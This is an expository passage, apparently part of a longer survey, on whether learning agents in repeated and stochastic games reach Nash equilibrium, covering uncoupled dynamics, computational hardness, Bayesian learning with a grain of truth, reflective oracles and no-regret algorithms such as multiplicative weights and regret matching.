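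One remedy is for each player to respond to where the other's policy is heading as well as to where it is. In matching pennies, if each player adds the latest change in its gradient to the gradient itself and takes small enough steps, the policies spiral in towards the equilibrium.

Averages can be misleading outside zero-sum games. If the two perfect learners in the matching game keep swapping between A and B, they never match, although each plays A half the time. Those averages form an equilibrium in which players choosing independently would match in half of all rounds. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that in some games the averages from fictitious play do not settle.

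### What no uncoupled rule can do

Researchers have proposed many learning rules, and each one failed to reach equilibrium in some games. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) gives a common reason, which is that the rules are *uncoupled*. A learning rule is uncoupled if an agent's adjustments can depend on its own payoffs and on everyone's current policies, but not on the other agents' payoffs. Most learning rules are uncoupled because agents can often see what others do but seldom know the others' payoffs.

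Their theorem concerns learning in continuous time without randomness. Each agent's policy changes according to

dxᵢ/dt = Fᵢ(x; uᵢ),

where x is the current joint policy and uᵢ is agent i's payoff function. They consider families of games that each have exactly one Nash equilibrium. A rule is *Nash-convergent* on such a family if, in every game, the equilibrium is a resting point and play approaches it from every starting point. They also require F to be continuously differentiable and the equilibrium to be stable in a strong sense, namely that every eigenvalue of F's Jacobian matrix there has a negative real part. The theorem is that for certain games, no uncoupled rule is Nash-convergent on any family that contains the game and all games sufficiently close to it.

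One of their examples has three players, who each show heads or tails. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. Player i gets 1 for showing tails against heads and aᵢ, a number close to 1, for showing heads against tails. In equilibrium, player 1 shows heads with the probability that makes player 3 indifferent, which is a₃/(1 + a₃). So the right policy for player 1 depends on player 3's payoffs, which player 1's rule can't use.

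Suppose all three numbers are 1, so that in equilibrium everyone tosses a fair coin. Now let player 1 drift to 52 per cent heads while the others stay at 50. If a₃ were 0.52/0.48, or about 1.08, this would be the equilibrium, and a Nash-convergent rule would have to keep player 1 there. Player 1's rule can't depend on a₃ if it is uncoupled, so it must also keep player 1 there when a₃ is 1. The rule therefore doesn't move player 1 back to 50 per cent, and the same argument applies to the other two players. This means the Jacobian matrix has only zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to zero and can't all have negative real parts. *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026) calls a₃ a hidden parameter that controls the equilibrium.

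The proof doesn't assume that the agents are rational or try to increase their payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that rational players who know their own payoffs and the others' actions are in equilibrium, as Aumann and Brandenburger noted, but that this knowledge doesn't guarantee that learners will reach equilibrium.

The theorem does not apply if agents can use one another's payoffs, because they could then calculate the equilibrium and move directly to it. In some families of games, such as two-player zero-sum games, an agent can infer the others' payoffs from its own, and uncoupled rules can converge. The theorem also assumes that F depends only on the current joint policy. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) describes uncoupled rules with extra internal variables, which let an agent anticipate where play is heading. Such rules can learn the mixed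 equilibrium of Hart and Mas-Colell's counterexample.

### What memory and randomness restore

Three years later, Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, allowed agents to randomise and to remember past rounds. Time now runs in separate rounds, and everyone sees everyone's actions. If an agent can respond only to the last round, no uncoupled rule that stays the same over time can guarantee reaching a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. (A pure equilibrium is one in which nobody randomises.) If it can respond to the last two rounds, the following rule is enough:

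1. If everyone has just played the same actions twice in a row, and your action is a best response to the others', play it again.
2. Otherwise, choose an action at random.

If all the agents happen to repeat an equilibrium, none has a reason to switch and they stay there forever. If they repeat anything else, at least one agent isn't best-responding and starts the search again. In the Up-Down game, the agents take about 20 rounds on average to settle on Down-Left. But with ten agents who have two actions each and only one equilibrium, each random draw lands on it with probability 1/1,024. They need to draw it twice in a row, which takes about a million rounds.

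Mixed equilibria are harder to reach. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that agents who remember a long enough stretch of recent play can make their long-run frequencies approach a joint policy in which nobody could gain more than a small amount, ε, by changing only their own policy. But remembering a fixed number of recent rounds, however large, isn't enough to make the probabilities they use in each round converge too. For that, agents need to control what they remember. In Hart and Mas-Colell's construction, agents search until they find a pattern of play that passes the test, then stop updating their memories and permanently play the frequencies recorded there.

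These rules work by exhaustive search. Hart and Mas-Colell show that even a mild requirement of sensible behaviour, such as never playing the currently worst action, rules out convergence in the three-player example.

Agents might not want to use such rules anyway. *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (Schipper, 2015) proves that no uncoupled rule both leads to Nash equilibrium in every finite game and is worth adopting against an opponent who has adopted it. Suppose the column player in the Up-Down game follows an uncoupled rule that leads to Nash equilibrium in every finite game. The row player can act as if Up were its better action. Because the rule doesn't use the row player's payoffs, it then leads the column player to Right, and the row player gets 3 a round instead of 2.

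### How hard equilibria are to compute

Even agents that know the whole game may be unable to find an equilibrium in a reasonable time. Computer scientists describe the difficulty of this problem using a class called PPAD, which is defined by a search task. An enormous number of points are joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. Given a point where a path begins, the task is to find another point where some path begins or ends. There must be one, but following the path could take exponentially many steps. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for this task.

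Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even with two players, and finding an approximate one can be too. *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (2026) builds on a 2009 result for two-player games with r actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1. In these games, it is PPAD-hard to find policies where neither player could gain more than 1/r by switching. Nobody has proved that PPAD-hard problems have no fast solution, but there is evidence from cryptography. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) cites several papers, including one from 2026, that derive the hardness of PPAD from problems that cryptographers believe to be hard.

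*Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) cites an October 2026 paper with a simple algorithm that breaks the "1/3 barrier" in two-player games. The earlier fast algorithm guaranteed only that neither player could gain more than about a third of the payoff range by changing strategy. It also cites an OpenAI paper titled *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. That hypothesis holds that a basic problem in logic takes exponential time, and researchers have used assumptions like it to estimate how slow equilibrium algorithms must be. If it is false, some of those estimates would be undermined, but equilibria wouldn't become easy to compute, because an algorithm can beat exponential time and still be far too slow.

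Economists have often argued that players will eventually reach equilibrium, however hard it is to compute. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) examines this argument. It allows a learning rule to use everyone's payoffs and take any number of steps, but requires each step to be quick to compute. The rule that moves straight toward an equilibrium doesn't meet this requirement, because its first step depends on knowing where the equilibrium is.

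Biggar and colleagues conjecture that a rule with quick steps can converge in every game only if PPAD problems are easy. They prove this for the rule that heads straight for an equilibrium, and get similar results for some other kinds of rule. The general conjecture is hard to settle because a rule with quick steps might take exponentially many of them, so its existence wouldn't immediately give a fast algorithm. Hart and Mas-Colell's search has quick steps, but it isn't a counterexample because it uses randomness and memory, while Biggar and colleagues consider rules in which the current joint policy fully determines the next one.

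### Equilibria that cycle

In stochastic games, an equilibrium can consist of policies that keep changing. In 2005, Martin Zinkevich, Amy Greenwald and Michael Littman gave a two-state example. Player 1 moves in state 1 and player 2 in state 2. Each can keep the game in its own state or send it to the other state. Each step of delay multiplies payoffs by 0.75.

| | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
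|---|---|---|
| **State 1, player 1 keeps** | 1 | 0 |
| **State 1, player 1 sends** | 0 | 3 |
| **State 2, player 2 keeps** | 3 | 1 |
| **State 2, player 2 sends** | 0 | 0 |

If player 2 always keeps, player 1 does better by sending (9 against 4). If player 1 always sends, player 2 also does better by sending (about 5.1 against 4). But if player 2 always sends, player 1 does better by keeping (4 against 0), and then player 2 does better by keeping too (4 against 0). That makes sending better for player 1 again, so no pair of policies that never change and never randomise is an equilibrium.

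There is one equilibrium with stationary policies, in which player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12. A program that learns only the value of each action can't find these probabilities, because keeping and sending are both worth 4 to the player whose turn it is. The game also has an equilibrium in which the players follow a schedule that repeats every five steps:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
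|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1, if in state 1** | keep | keep | keep | send | send |
| **Player 2, if in state 2** | keep | keep | send | send | keep |

Neither player can gain by departing from the schedule at any step. A player about to move expects more than 4.2 at every step, compared with 4 in the stationary equilibrium. A standard way of computing policies, working backwards from a distant final round, leads to this cycle and never finds the stationary equilibrium. Because the players' policies cycle, an agent's target can move in this game even though neither player is learning.

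### Where learning does converge

Convergence is easier to prove for games with special structure. In a *potential game*, whenever any one agent changes its action alone, its payoff changes by the same amount as a single function of the joint action, called the potential. The stag hunt is an example, with a potential of 0 if both hunters choose hare, −1 if both choose stag and −2 if they choose differently. If the hunters take turns and switch only when they gain, every switch raises the potential. There are only four joint actions, so they must soon stop switching, and they can stop only at an equilibrium.

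Convergence still depends on the learning rule. If one hunter has chosen stag and the other hare, and both switch at once to their best replies, they swap choices and the potential stays at −2. They can keep swapping forever, like the perfect learners in the matching game, which is also a potential game. Proofs of convergence therefore usually require agents to move one at a time, take small steps or randomise.

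According to Hart and Mas-Colell, the games in which uncoupled rules can converge include two-player zero-sum games, two-player potential games and games that players can solve by repeatedly eliminating dominated actions. Researchers have extended some of these results to games with several states. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2026) describes work from the same year by Jordan and Kamgarpour on potential games in which each player's state depends only on that player's own actions. Jordan and Kamgarpour show that players can learn an approximate equilibrium without communicating, even if they only partly observe their own states. The learning time grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential.

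Etesami's own result does not require a potential function, but it still assumes separate states. Each player sees only its own state, actions and payoffs, and updates its policy after every step. For any payoffs, the players' average behaviour approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, with an error roughly proportional to 1/√T after T steps. To prove that the current policies approach a Nash equilibrium, Etesami needs an extra stability condition, which is roughly that the players' combined payoff gradient points partly towards the equilibrium whatever the players' policies. Matching pennies narrowly fails this condition because the combined gradient is always at right angles to the direction of the equilibrium, so players who follow it in tiny steps circle the equilibrium.

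## Responding to beliefs about the other agents

An agent that doesn't know the others' policies, and can't count on them to play an equilibrium, can start with a *prior belief*, which gives a probability to each policy the others might be following. After every round it applies Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of policies that made the observed actions likely and lowers the rest. It aims to play the best response to its current belief, as Kadane and Larkey recommended.

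These beliefs are about policies for the whole repeated game, so they can cover opponents who learn or retaliate. In the earlier example, a coin toss decided whether the opponent played tit-for-tat or always defected, and the agent knew the true odds. Here the agent may start with the wrong odds, or its beliefs may leave out the opponent's real policy.

### Counting past moves

Fictitious play, in which a player responds to how often the opponent has taken each action, is the simplest case. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, describes the belief behind it. The player is certain that the opponent plays heads with the same probability q in every round, whatever has happened so far, but doesn't know q. If every value of q is equally likely at first, then after h heads in n rounds the player's probability for heads in the next round is (h + 1)/(n +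 2). For example, seven heads in ten rounds give 2/3. Because the player thinks the opponent never reacts, the best response is to maximise the payoff of each round separately, however patient the player is.

If each player responds to the other's past moves but believes the other does not, both beliefs are wrong. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) compares this to two players who are each certain of being more sophisticated than the other.

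The mistake can lead to heavy losses. Suppose the row player in matching pennies, who wins when the coins match, uses fictitious play and shows heads whenever the column player has shown heads and tails equally often. The column player alternates, starting with tails. In round 1 the row player shows heads and loses. Tails is now ahead, so the row player shows tails in round 2, but the column player shows heads. The counts are then level again, and the pattern repeats. The row player loses every round, yet its estimate of q approaches 1/2 and it keeps expecting to break even. If its prior had given even a small probability to alternation, it would soon have noticed the pattern.

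### A grain of truth

In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved that players with good enough beliefs about one another's strategies will eventually play much as they would in a Nash equilibrium. The players repeat a game forever, see one another's actions and know their own payoffs. Each maximises its expected discounted payoff given its beliefs. They don't need to know the others' payoffs or believe that the others are rational.

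The condition on beliefs compares two probability distributions over infinite histories of play. Let μ be the distribution that the players' actual policies produce, and μᵢ the one that player i expects. The condition, called *absolute continuity*, is that for every event E and every player i,

if μ(E) > 0, then μᵢ(E) > 0.

No player may give zero probability to something that really could happen, including events that span infinitely many rounds, such as "the opponent never defects". Players meet this condition if each one's prior gives positive probability, however small, to the policies the others are actually using. Such a prior contains a *grain of truth*.

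A small grain of truth is enough because Bayes' rule limits how often the player can be badly surprised. Suppose the opponent doesn't randomise and the prior gives its true policy a probability of 1/1,000. The probability that the prior gave to everything seen so far can then never fall below 1/1,000, since the true policy alone contributes that much. Each time the player gives the opponent's next action a probability below 1/2, that probability falls by more than half. This can happen at most nine times, because a tenth would take it below 1/1,000. If the opponent randomises, the player learns the probability of each action but still can't tell which one will come next.

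The theorem concludes that for any ε, however small, there will almost surely come a time after which play is within ε of what some ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game would produce. (In an ε-Nash equilibrium, nobody could gain more than ε by changing policy alone.)

### Four policies for the prisoner's dilemma

Two players play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, discounted by a factor of 0.8 per round. Each player believes the other is using one of four policies. Three of them start defecting in rounds 1, 2 and 3 respectively, and the fourth never defects first. All four defect forever once either player has defected. The table gives the row player's total payoff.

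| | Against: from round 1 | From round 2 | From round 3 | Never first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Defect from round 1** | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| **Defect from round 2** | 4 | 7 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| **Defect from round 3** | 4 | 6.2 | 8.6 | 11.16 |
| **Never defect first** | 4 | 6.2 | 7.96 | 15 |

Suppose both players start by giving each policy a probability of 1/4. Never defecting first has the highest expected payoff, 8.29, compared with 8 for defecting at once, so both players cooperate. Each round of cooperation rules out one policy, and after round 3 each player is correctly certain that the other will never defect first.

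Now suppose that both give a probability of 1/2 to defection from round 1 and 1/6 to each of the others. Defecting at once is worth 7 and never defecting first is worth 6.86, so both defect in round 1 and forever after. Each gets 5 instead of 15. This outcome is consistent with the theorem, since their beliefs contained a grain of truth, their forecasts became accurate and they reached an equilibrium. But the theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium players will reach, and here that depended on a modest change in their priors.

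Players' beliefs become accurate only about what they observe. Suppose a player thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the opponent always defects, and a 10 per cent chance that it uses suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies the player's last move. Cooperating once to find out has an expected payoff of 4.77, and defecting forever gives 5, so the player defects. Both possible policies then defect every time, so the 10 per cent estimate never changes. If the opponent is using suspicious tit-for-tat, the player predicts every action correctly but gets 5, when always cooperating would have given it 12.

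If the opponent is sure that the player will always defect, both agents are best-responding to their beliefs. Their policies are not a Nash equilibrium, since the player would gain by cooperating. But they produce the same actions as two policies of always defecting, which are an equilibrium. This is why Kalai and Lehrer's conclusion is about the agents' actions and not the policies behind them.

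### Evil twins

For any prior over the four policies, one of the four is a best response, which makes it easy for both players to have a grain of truth. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses an infinite version of the set, with a policy for each round in which defection could begin. It points out that if tit-for-tat is added, the best response may no longer be in the set. In the earlier coin-toss example, the best response was to defect once and then cooperate with tit-for-tat, and no policy in the enlarged set does that.

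A player cannot avoid the problem by giving some probability to everything. For any method of forecasting an opponent's next action, there is a policy that shows heads whenever the method gives heads a probability of 1/2 or less, and tails otherwise. Against that policy, the forecast is off by at least 1/2 in every round. Every player will therefore fail to predict some opponents, and the hope is that nobody would have a reason to play the way those opponents do.

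Nachbar shows how this hope can fail in matching pennies. Each player believes that the other always shows heads, always shows tails, or tosses a fair coin in every round, and gives each possibility some weight. One best response is to show either side in round 1 and then assume that the opponent will keep repeating its first action. Suppose both players start with heads. From then on, the row player, who wants to match, shows heads, and the column player, who wants to mismatch, shows tails. After round 2, the row player has seen heads and then tails, so the fair coin is the only policy it considered that still fits. It believes this forever, even though it loses every round after the first. Each player's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, but the other player had ruled that policy out.

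Longer lists don't help, as Nachbar proved. The 2003 version of the theorem concerns the sets of policies that the two players consider possible for each other, and three conditions on those sets:

- They are *learnable* if, whenever both players use policies from the sets, each player's forecasts become accurate in almost all rounds.
- They are *consistent* if each player has a best response, or a policy as close to one as we like, among the policies the other considers possible.
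- They are *diverse* if they include simple variations on their own members. When one player's set contains a deterministic policy, the other's must contain policies that use the same calculation with the actions relabelled. When a set contains a policy that randomises, it must also contain a deterministic policy that sticks to actions the first one takes with more than some minimum probability.

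In matching pennies, the three conditions conflict for the following reason:

1. Take any deterministic policy s that the column player considers possible for the row player. The column player could work out what s will show next and show the opposite. Nachbar calls this policy the *evil twin* of s.
2. The twin is just s with heads and tails exchanged, so diversity puts it among the policies that the row player considers possible.
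3. If the row player used s against the twin, learnability means that it would come to forecast the twin's actions accurately. It would then see that s was going to keep losing.
4. A best response to a belief must remain a best response in every situation that the belief allows. The row player would want to abandon s in this situation, so s is not a best response.
5. If a policy that randomises were a best response, any deterministic policy that chose among the same actions would be one too. Diversity puts such a policy in the set, and step 4 has already ruled it out.

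No policy in the set is therefore a best response, and consistency fails.

The theorem covers two players who repeat a finite game forever, discount later payoffs and see each other's actions. If neither player has an action that is at least as good as every other whatever the opponent does, the conditions conflict when players are impatient enough. If each player can guarantee itself more by randomising than with any single action, they conflict however patient the players are. Matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and the battle of the sexes all meet this second requirement. The theorem does not apply to the prisoner's dilemma because defection is always at least as good as cooperation in a single round, so an impatient player can defect forever.

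The usual ways of limiting complexity, such as allowing only policies that remember ten rounds or only those a computer program can carry out, all produce diverse sets. A player who can learn to predict everything in such a set needs a policy too complicated to belong to it. Prediction may still succeed in practice, but the theorem means that caution alone can't guarantee success, and that beliefs that satisfy the first two conditions must already rule out some simple alternatives, much as an equilibrium does.

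### Payoffs the other player doesn't know

Nachbar's theorem applies only to diverse beliefs. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Foster and Young found games in which rational players cannot predict each other, whatever their beliefs.

In one example, Ann and Bob play matching pennies once a day for small prizes, such as an ice cream or a milkshake. Each knows how much they like their own prizes but not how much the other likes theirs. Suppose both are good forecasters and care only about today's prize. If one were certain to show heads, the other would foresee it and also choose a definite action. But no pair of definite actions suits both, so at least one must be about to randomise.

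A rational player randomises only if both actions are equally good. Suppose Bob wins when his coin differs from Ann's, and his prize is worth b if hers shows heads and 1 if it shows tails. He is indifferent only if his forecast of heads is 1/(1 + b). His forecast depends on his beliefs and the history so far, and there are only countably many possible histories. If b can be any number in some range, the chance that one of his forecasts ever equals 1/(1 + b) is zero. The same is true of Ann, so neither will ever randomise, and in every round at least one of them is forecasting badly.

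James Jordan used this argument in 1993 for players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young extended it to patient players, who might be indifferent because of what happens later. Their theorem starts with a finite two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium gives some probability to every action. Before play begins, each payoff changes by a small independent random amount drawn from a continuous distribution. Both players know the distribution, but each sees only its own payoffs. They are perfectly rational and learn only from observed actions, by any method. A player learns to predict if the average squared difference between its forecasts and the opponent's real probabilities shrinks to zero. If the random changes are small enough, then for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict and that play doesn't come close to equilibrium.

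Equilibrium play depends on payoffs the player can't see, which is also the difficulty for Hart and Mas-Colell's uncoupled rules. Under Harsanyi's purification argument, a forecast of about 50 per cent heads may be accurate for the whole population of people whose tastes Ann might face, but it is inaccurate for Bob, who has already settled on one side of the coin. Foster and Young accept that the players' average behaviour may still approach equilibrium, as it does when both use fictitious play in matching pennies. A player who needs only to break even may not mind the inaccurate forecast, but one who hoped to understand this particular opponent has learned very little.

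### Programs that can ask about one another

Two programs that try to predict each other by simulation may never finish, because the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on. In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed the *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that avoids this problem. A program can query the oracle about whether the probability that program T outputs 1 on input x is greater than p, even if T itself uses the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

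Random answers keep the oracle consistent. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program is more likely than not to output 1, and then does the opposite of what the oracle answers. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so both answers are false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle is then allowed to answer at random. The proof that an oracle can be consistent about all programs at once uses an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, which is also used to prove Nash's result.

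Leike and colleagues used these oracles to build a large class of policies with a grain of truth. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, give a fuller treatment, including a proof for Kalai and Lehrer's original setting that the earlier paper lacked. The class consists of every policy that a program can carry out with coin tosses and access to one shared oracle. It contains all ordinary computable policies, and it contains best responses to beliefs about itself, for three reasons:

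1. We can list all the programs, so a prior can give each policy in the class a positive probability. Some programs never produce an output, but the oracle's answers fill in the missing probabilities so that every program on the list defines a policy.
2. A program with the oracle can compute what this prior predicts, and therefore the expected payoff of each action, to any precision.
3. The oracle lets the program choose the best action even when two are tied. Suppose actions A and B are worth V(A) and V(B), on a scale from 0 to 1. The program describes a second program that outputs A with probability ½(V(A) − V(B) + 1), and asks the oracle whether this is more than 1/2. If A is worth 0.7 and B is worth 0.5, the probability is 0.6 and the answer is yes. If they are equally good, either answer will do.

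An ordinary program would get stuck on the third step, because it can only keep refining its estimates of two equal values and can never establish that they are equal.

If all players in a known repeated game use such best responses, each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth about the others, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. In matching pennies, very impatient players end up choosing each action with probability close to one half, because their two actions are tied and the oracle breaks the tie at random.

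Nachbar's theorem doesn't rule this out because the class isn't diverse in the sense it requires. The class includes the necessary relabelled policies, but some of its randomising policies have no deterministic counterpart in the class. Wyeth and colleagues describe a policy that, in round t, queries the oracle for what the t-th program on the list would do, and then does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class is on the list, so this policy is certain to differ from each of them at least once. Step 5 of Nachbar's argument therefore fails. The deterministic versions of a best response exist, but no program with the oracle can carry them out.

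Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply because a program must be able to compute the payoffs. Only countably many numbers are computable, so a number drawn from a continuous distribution is almost never computable. The oracle can also influence the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value. But if the continuous distribution represents tastes that could really take any value, the impossibility remains.

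### When the game is unknown too

A player who doesn't know the game may never learn enough about it, even if the player's beliefs contain a grain of truth. The player who gave a 10 per cent chance to suspicious tit-for-tat had already missed a worthwhile discovery, because testing seemed likely to lose too much payoff. In an unknown game, an untested action might also do permanent damage, so a player who maximises expected payoff may never try it.

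Leike and colleagues therefore use *Thompson sampling*, a method from 1933. The agent draws one complete hypothesis about the game and the other players at random, according to its current beliefs. It follows the best policy for that hypothesis until later payoffs carry only a small share of the remaining weight, then updates its beliefs and draws again. If each round of delay multiplies payoffs by 0.8 and the share is 10 per cent, this stretch lasts 11 rounds. The share shrinks over time, so the stretches get longer. An agent with a 10 per cent belief in suspicious tit-for-tat would act on it in about one draw in ten, and would soon discover whether it was true.

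These agents approach equilibrium in any computable game if they have a suitable prior over every environment that a program with the oracle can produce. For any ε > 0, the probability that each agent's policy is within ε of a best response tends to 1. The agents don't need to know the rules at the start, or even that other agents exist.

Exploration can leave agents worse off, as the four policies for the prisoner's dilemma show. Two players who gave each policy a probability of 1/4 and maximised their expected payoffs cooperated forever. If they use Thompson sampling instead, each draws one of the four policies and plays the best response to it. Cooperating indefinitely is the best response only to the opponent who never defects first. Each player has a 1/4 chance of drawing that policy, so both draw it one time in 16. Otherwise at least one player defects by round 2, and both defect from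 then on. Each is then best-responding to the other, but their own exploration put them in that position. The convergence theorem compares each agent's performance with what it can still achieve, so permanent mutual defection counts as a success.

### How far the oracle is from a real program

No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues proved that at least one is *limit-computable*, which means that a program can produce an endless series of guesses that converge on the oracle's answers. At stage k, the program has provisional answers to the first k questions, to a precision of 2⁻ᵏ. It checks them by running the programs in those questions for k steps. If running them for longer exposes a contradiction, it must revise earlier answers.

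The policies built on the oracle are limit-computable as well. Wyeth and colleagues say that their solution can be approximated arbitrarily closely, which is true in the long run, but there is no stage at which the program can determine how large its remaining error is or whether a revision is coming. The convergence results also apply to agents that have the finished oracle, and don't show how well agents would do with an early approximation.

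The players must also share the same oracle. Many reflective oracles are possible because the rules don't specify how to answer when a probability exactly equals p or when a program never halts. Wyeth and colleagues call the sharing assumption critical and find it hard to justify in the real world, though they suggest it might suit members of a common culture. A shared oracle makes everyone resolve ties the same way, so it seems to provide some of the coordination that Nachbar thought players would need before the game began. The class shows mathematically that rational players can have a grain of truth about a rich set of opponents, but it is much weaker evidence that players who had arranged nothing in advance would have one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) builds a related oracle for agents that also have to predict themselves.

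*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, lets the agent use hypotheses that are correct but incomplete. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent maximises its expected payoff in the worst case that the set allows. For example, the hypothesis "The opponent shows heads in every even-numbered round" doesn't specify what happens in the odd-numbered rounds, so it can be true of an opponent too complicated for the agent to model. In matching pennies, an agent that came to accept this hypothesis would win every even-numbered round and toss a fair coin in the others.

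## Regret as a target that needs no prediction

Even an agent that reasons well can badly mispredict the other agents. Another approach is to calculate, after the rounds are over, how much more the agent could have earned if the others had made the same moves. This shortfall is the agent's *regret*. Calculating it requires no prior beliefs or equilibrium, and an agent can keep it low without knowing anyone else's payoffs.

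### External regret and swap regret

Suppose an agent plays n rounds. Let aᵗ be the action it took in round t, and let uᵗ(a) be what action a would have earned in that round against the others' actual moves. The agent's *external regret* per round is

max over a of (1/n) Σ [uᵗ(a) − uᵗ(aᵗ)],

which is how much more the best single action would have earned. The fictitious player who lost every round of matching pennies to an alternating opponent earned −1 a round. Always showing heads would have won half the rounds and earned 0, so that player's external regret was 1 per round.

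*Swap regret* allows a more detailed second thought. Let φ be a rule that replaces each action with some action, such as "wherever I threw Rock, throw Paper instead". Swap regret per round is

max over φ of (1/n) Σ [uᵗ(φ(aᵗ)) − uᵗ(aᵗ)].

The mediator described earlier tells both players of rock-paper-scissors to throw the same random shape. If each shape comes up a third of the time, players who obey have no external regret, because no single shape would have earned more than their ties. But a player who had replaced Rock with Paper, Paper with Scissors and Scissors with Rock would have won every round, so each player has a swap regret of 1.

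Swap regret is never lower than external regret, because φ can replace every action with a single fixed action. Intuitively, as Hartline (2026) explains in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, an agent that acts differently in different rounds shows that it had some information about how those rounds differed, and low swap regret means that it made full use of that information.

Researchers call a learning rule *no-regret* if its regret per round shrinks towards zero over time, whatever the other agents do. No deterministic rule is no-regret, because an opponent who knows the rule can predict the agent's next action and give it a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1. The agent's total payoff is then 0, while at least one action would have had a payoff of 1 in at least half the rounds. Nachbar's evil twin uses the same trick. An agent can defend itself by randomising,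 because the opponent then has to move without knowing which action the agent will take.

### Multiplying weights

The standard no-regret algorithm is *multiplicative weights*. With payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, it works as follows:

1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. Choose each action with probability proportional to its weight.
3. After the round, multiply each action's weight by (1 + ε)ᵘ, where u is what that action earned or would have earned.
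4. Go back to step 2.

The number ε sets how fast the agent adapts. If ε is 1, an action's weight doubles whenever its reward is 1. Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 in the first two rounds and 0 in the next two, and action B gives 0 in the first two and 1 in the next two.

| Round | Weights of A and B | Chance of A | Chance of B | Action that pays | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
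| 1 | 1, 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | A | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2, 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | A | 0.67 |
| 3 | 4, 1 | 4/5 | 1/5 | B | 0.20 |
| 4 | 4, 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | B | 0.33 |

The agent expects to earn 1.7 in total. Playing either action in every round would have earned 2, so its external regret is 0.3, or 0.075 per round.

A smaller ε makes the agent less likely to chase such reversals, but slower to learn which action is good. For k actions and n rounds, setting ε to √(ln k / n) keeps the expected external regret per round below 2√(ln k / n). With two actions, this bound is 0.17 after 100 rounds and 0.017 after 10,000. With 1,000 actions, it is only about three times as large.

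This version requires knowing the payoff that every action would have given. An agent that sees only its own payoff can estimate the others by dividing the payoff it received by the probability with which it chose that action, and recording 0 for all other actions. For example, if it chose an action with probability 1/4 and received 1, it records 4. These estimates are far off in any one round but correct on average, as long as the agent gives every action some chance. The agent learns more slowly as a result. According to Hartline, the best-known algorithm of this kind has a regret of at most 2.63√(k ln k / n) for k actions and n rounds. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, that is about 0.03. With 1,000 actions and the same number of rounds, the bound is above 1, the largest regret possible, so it gives no guarantee.

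### Regret matching

*Regret matching* is even simpler and has no ε to choose. The agent keeps a running total of its regret for not having played each action, and plays each action with probability proportional to its total, treating negative totals as zero.

Suppose an agent throws Rock in the first round of rock-paper-scissors and loses to Paper. Paper would have earned 1 more and Scissors 2 more. In round 2 it therefore throws Paper with probability 1/3 and Scissors with probability 2/3. Say it throws Scissors and loses to Rock. Rock would have earned 1 more and Paper 2 more, which brings the totals to 1 for Rock, 3 for Paper and 2 for Scissors. The probabilities for round 3 are then 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

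With these probabilities, the opponent can't push the vector of three regrets further in the direction it already points. If the opponent throws Rock in round 3, the agent expects to earn 1/6. The expected changes in regret are −1/6 for Rock, 5/6 for Paper and −7/6 for Scissors. Multiplying each change by the current total for that action and adding the results gives (−1 + 15 − 14)/6, which is 0. The same happens whatever the opponent throws. The vector's expected change is therefore at right angles to it, so its length grows only in proportion to √n, and regret per round shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Garrido-Merchán derives the algorithm from David Blackwell's 1956 theorem about when a player can steer a list of average payoffs into a chosen region. Here that region is where no regret is positive.

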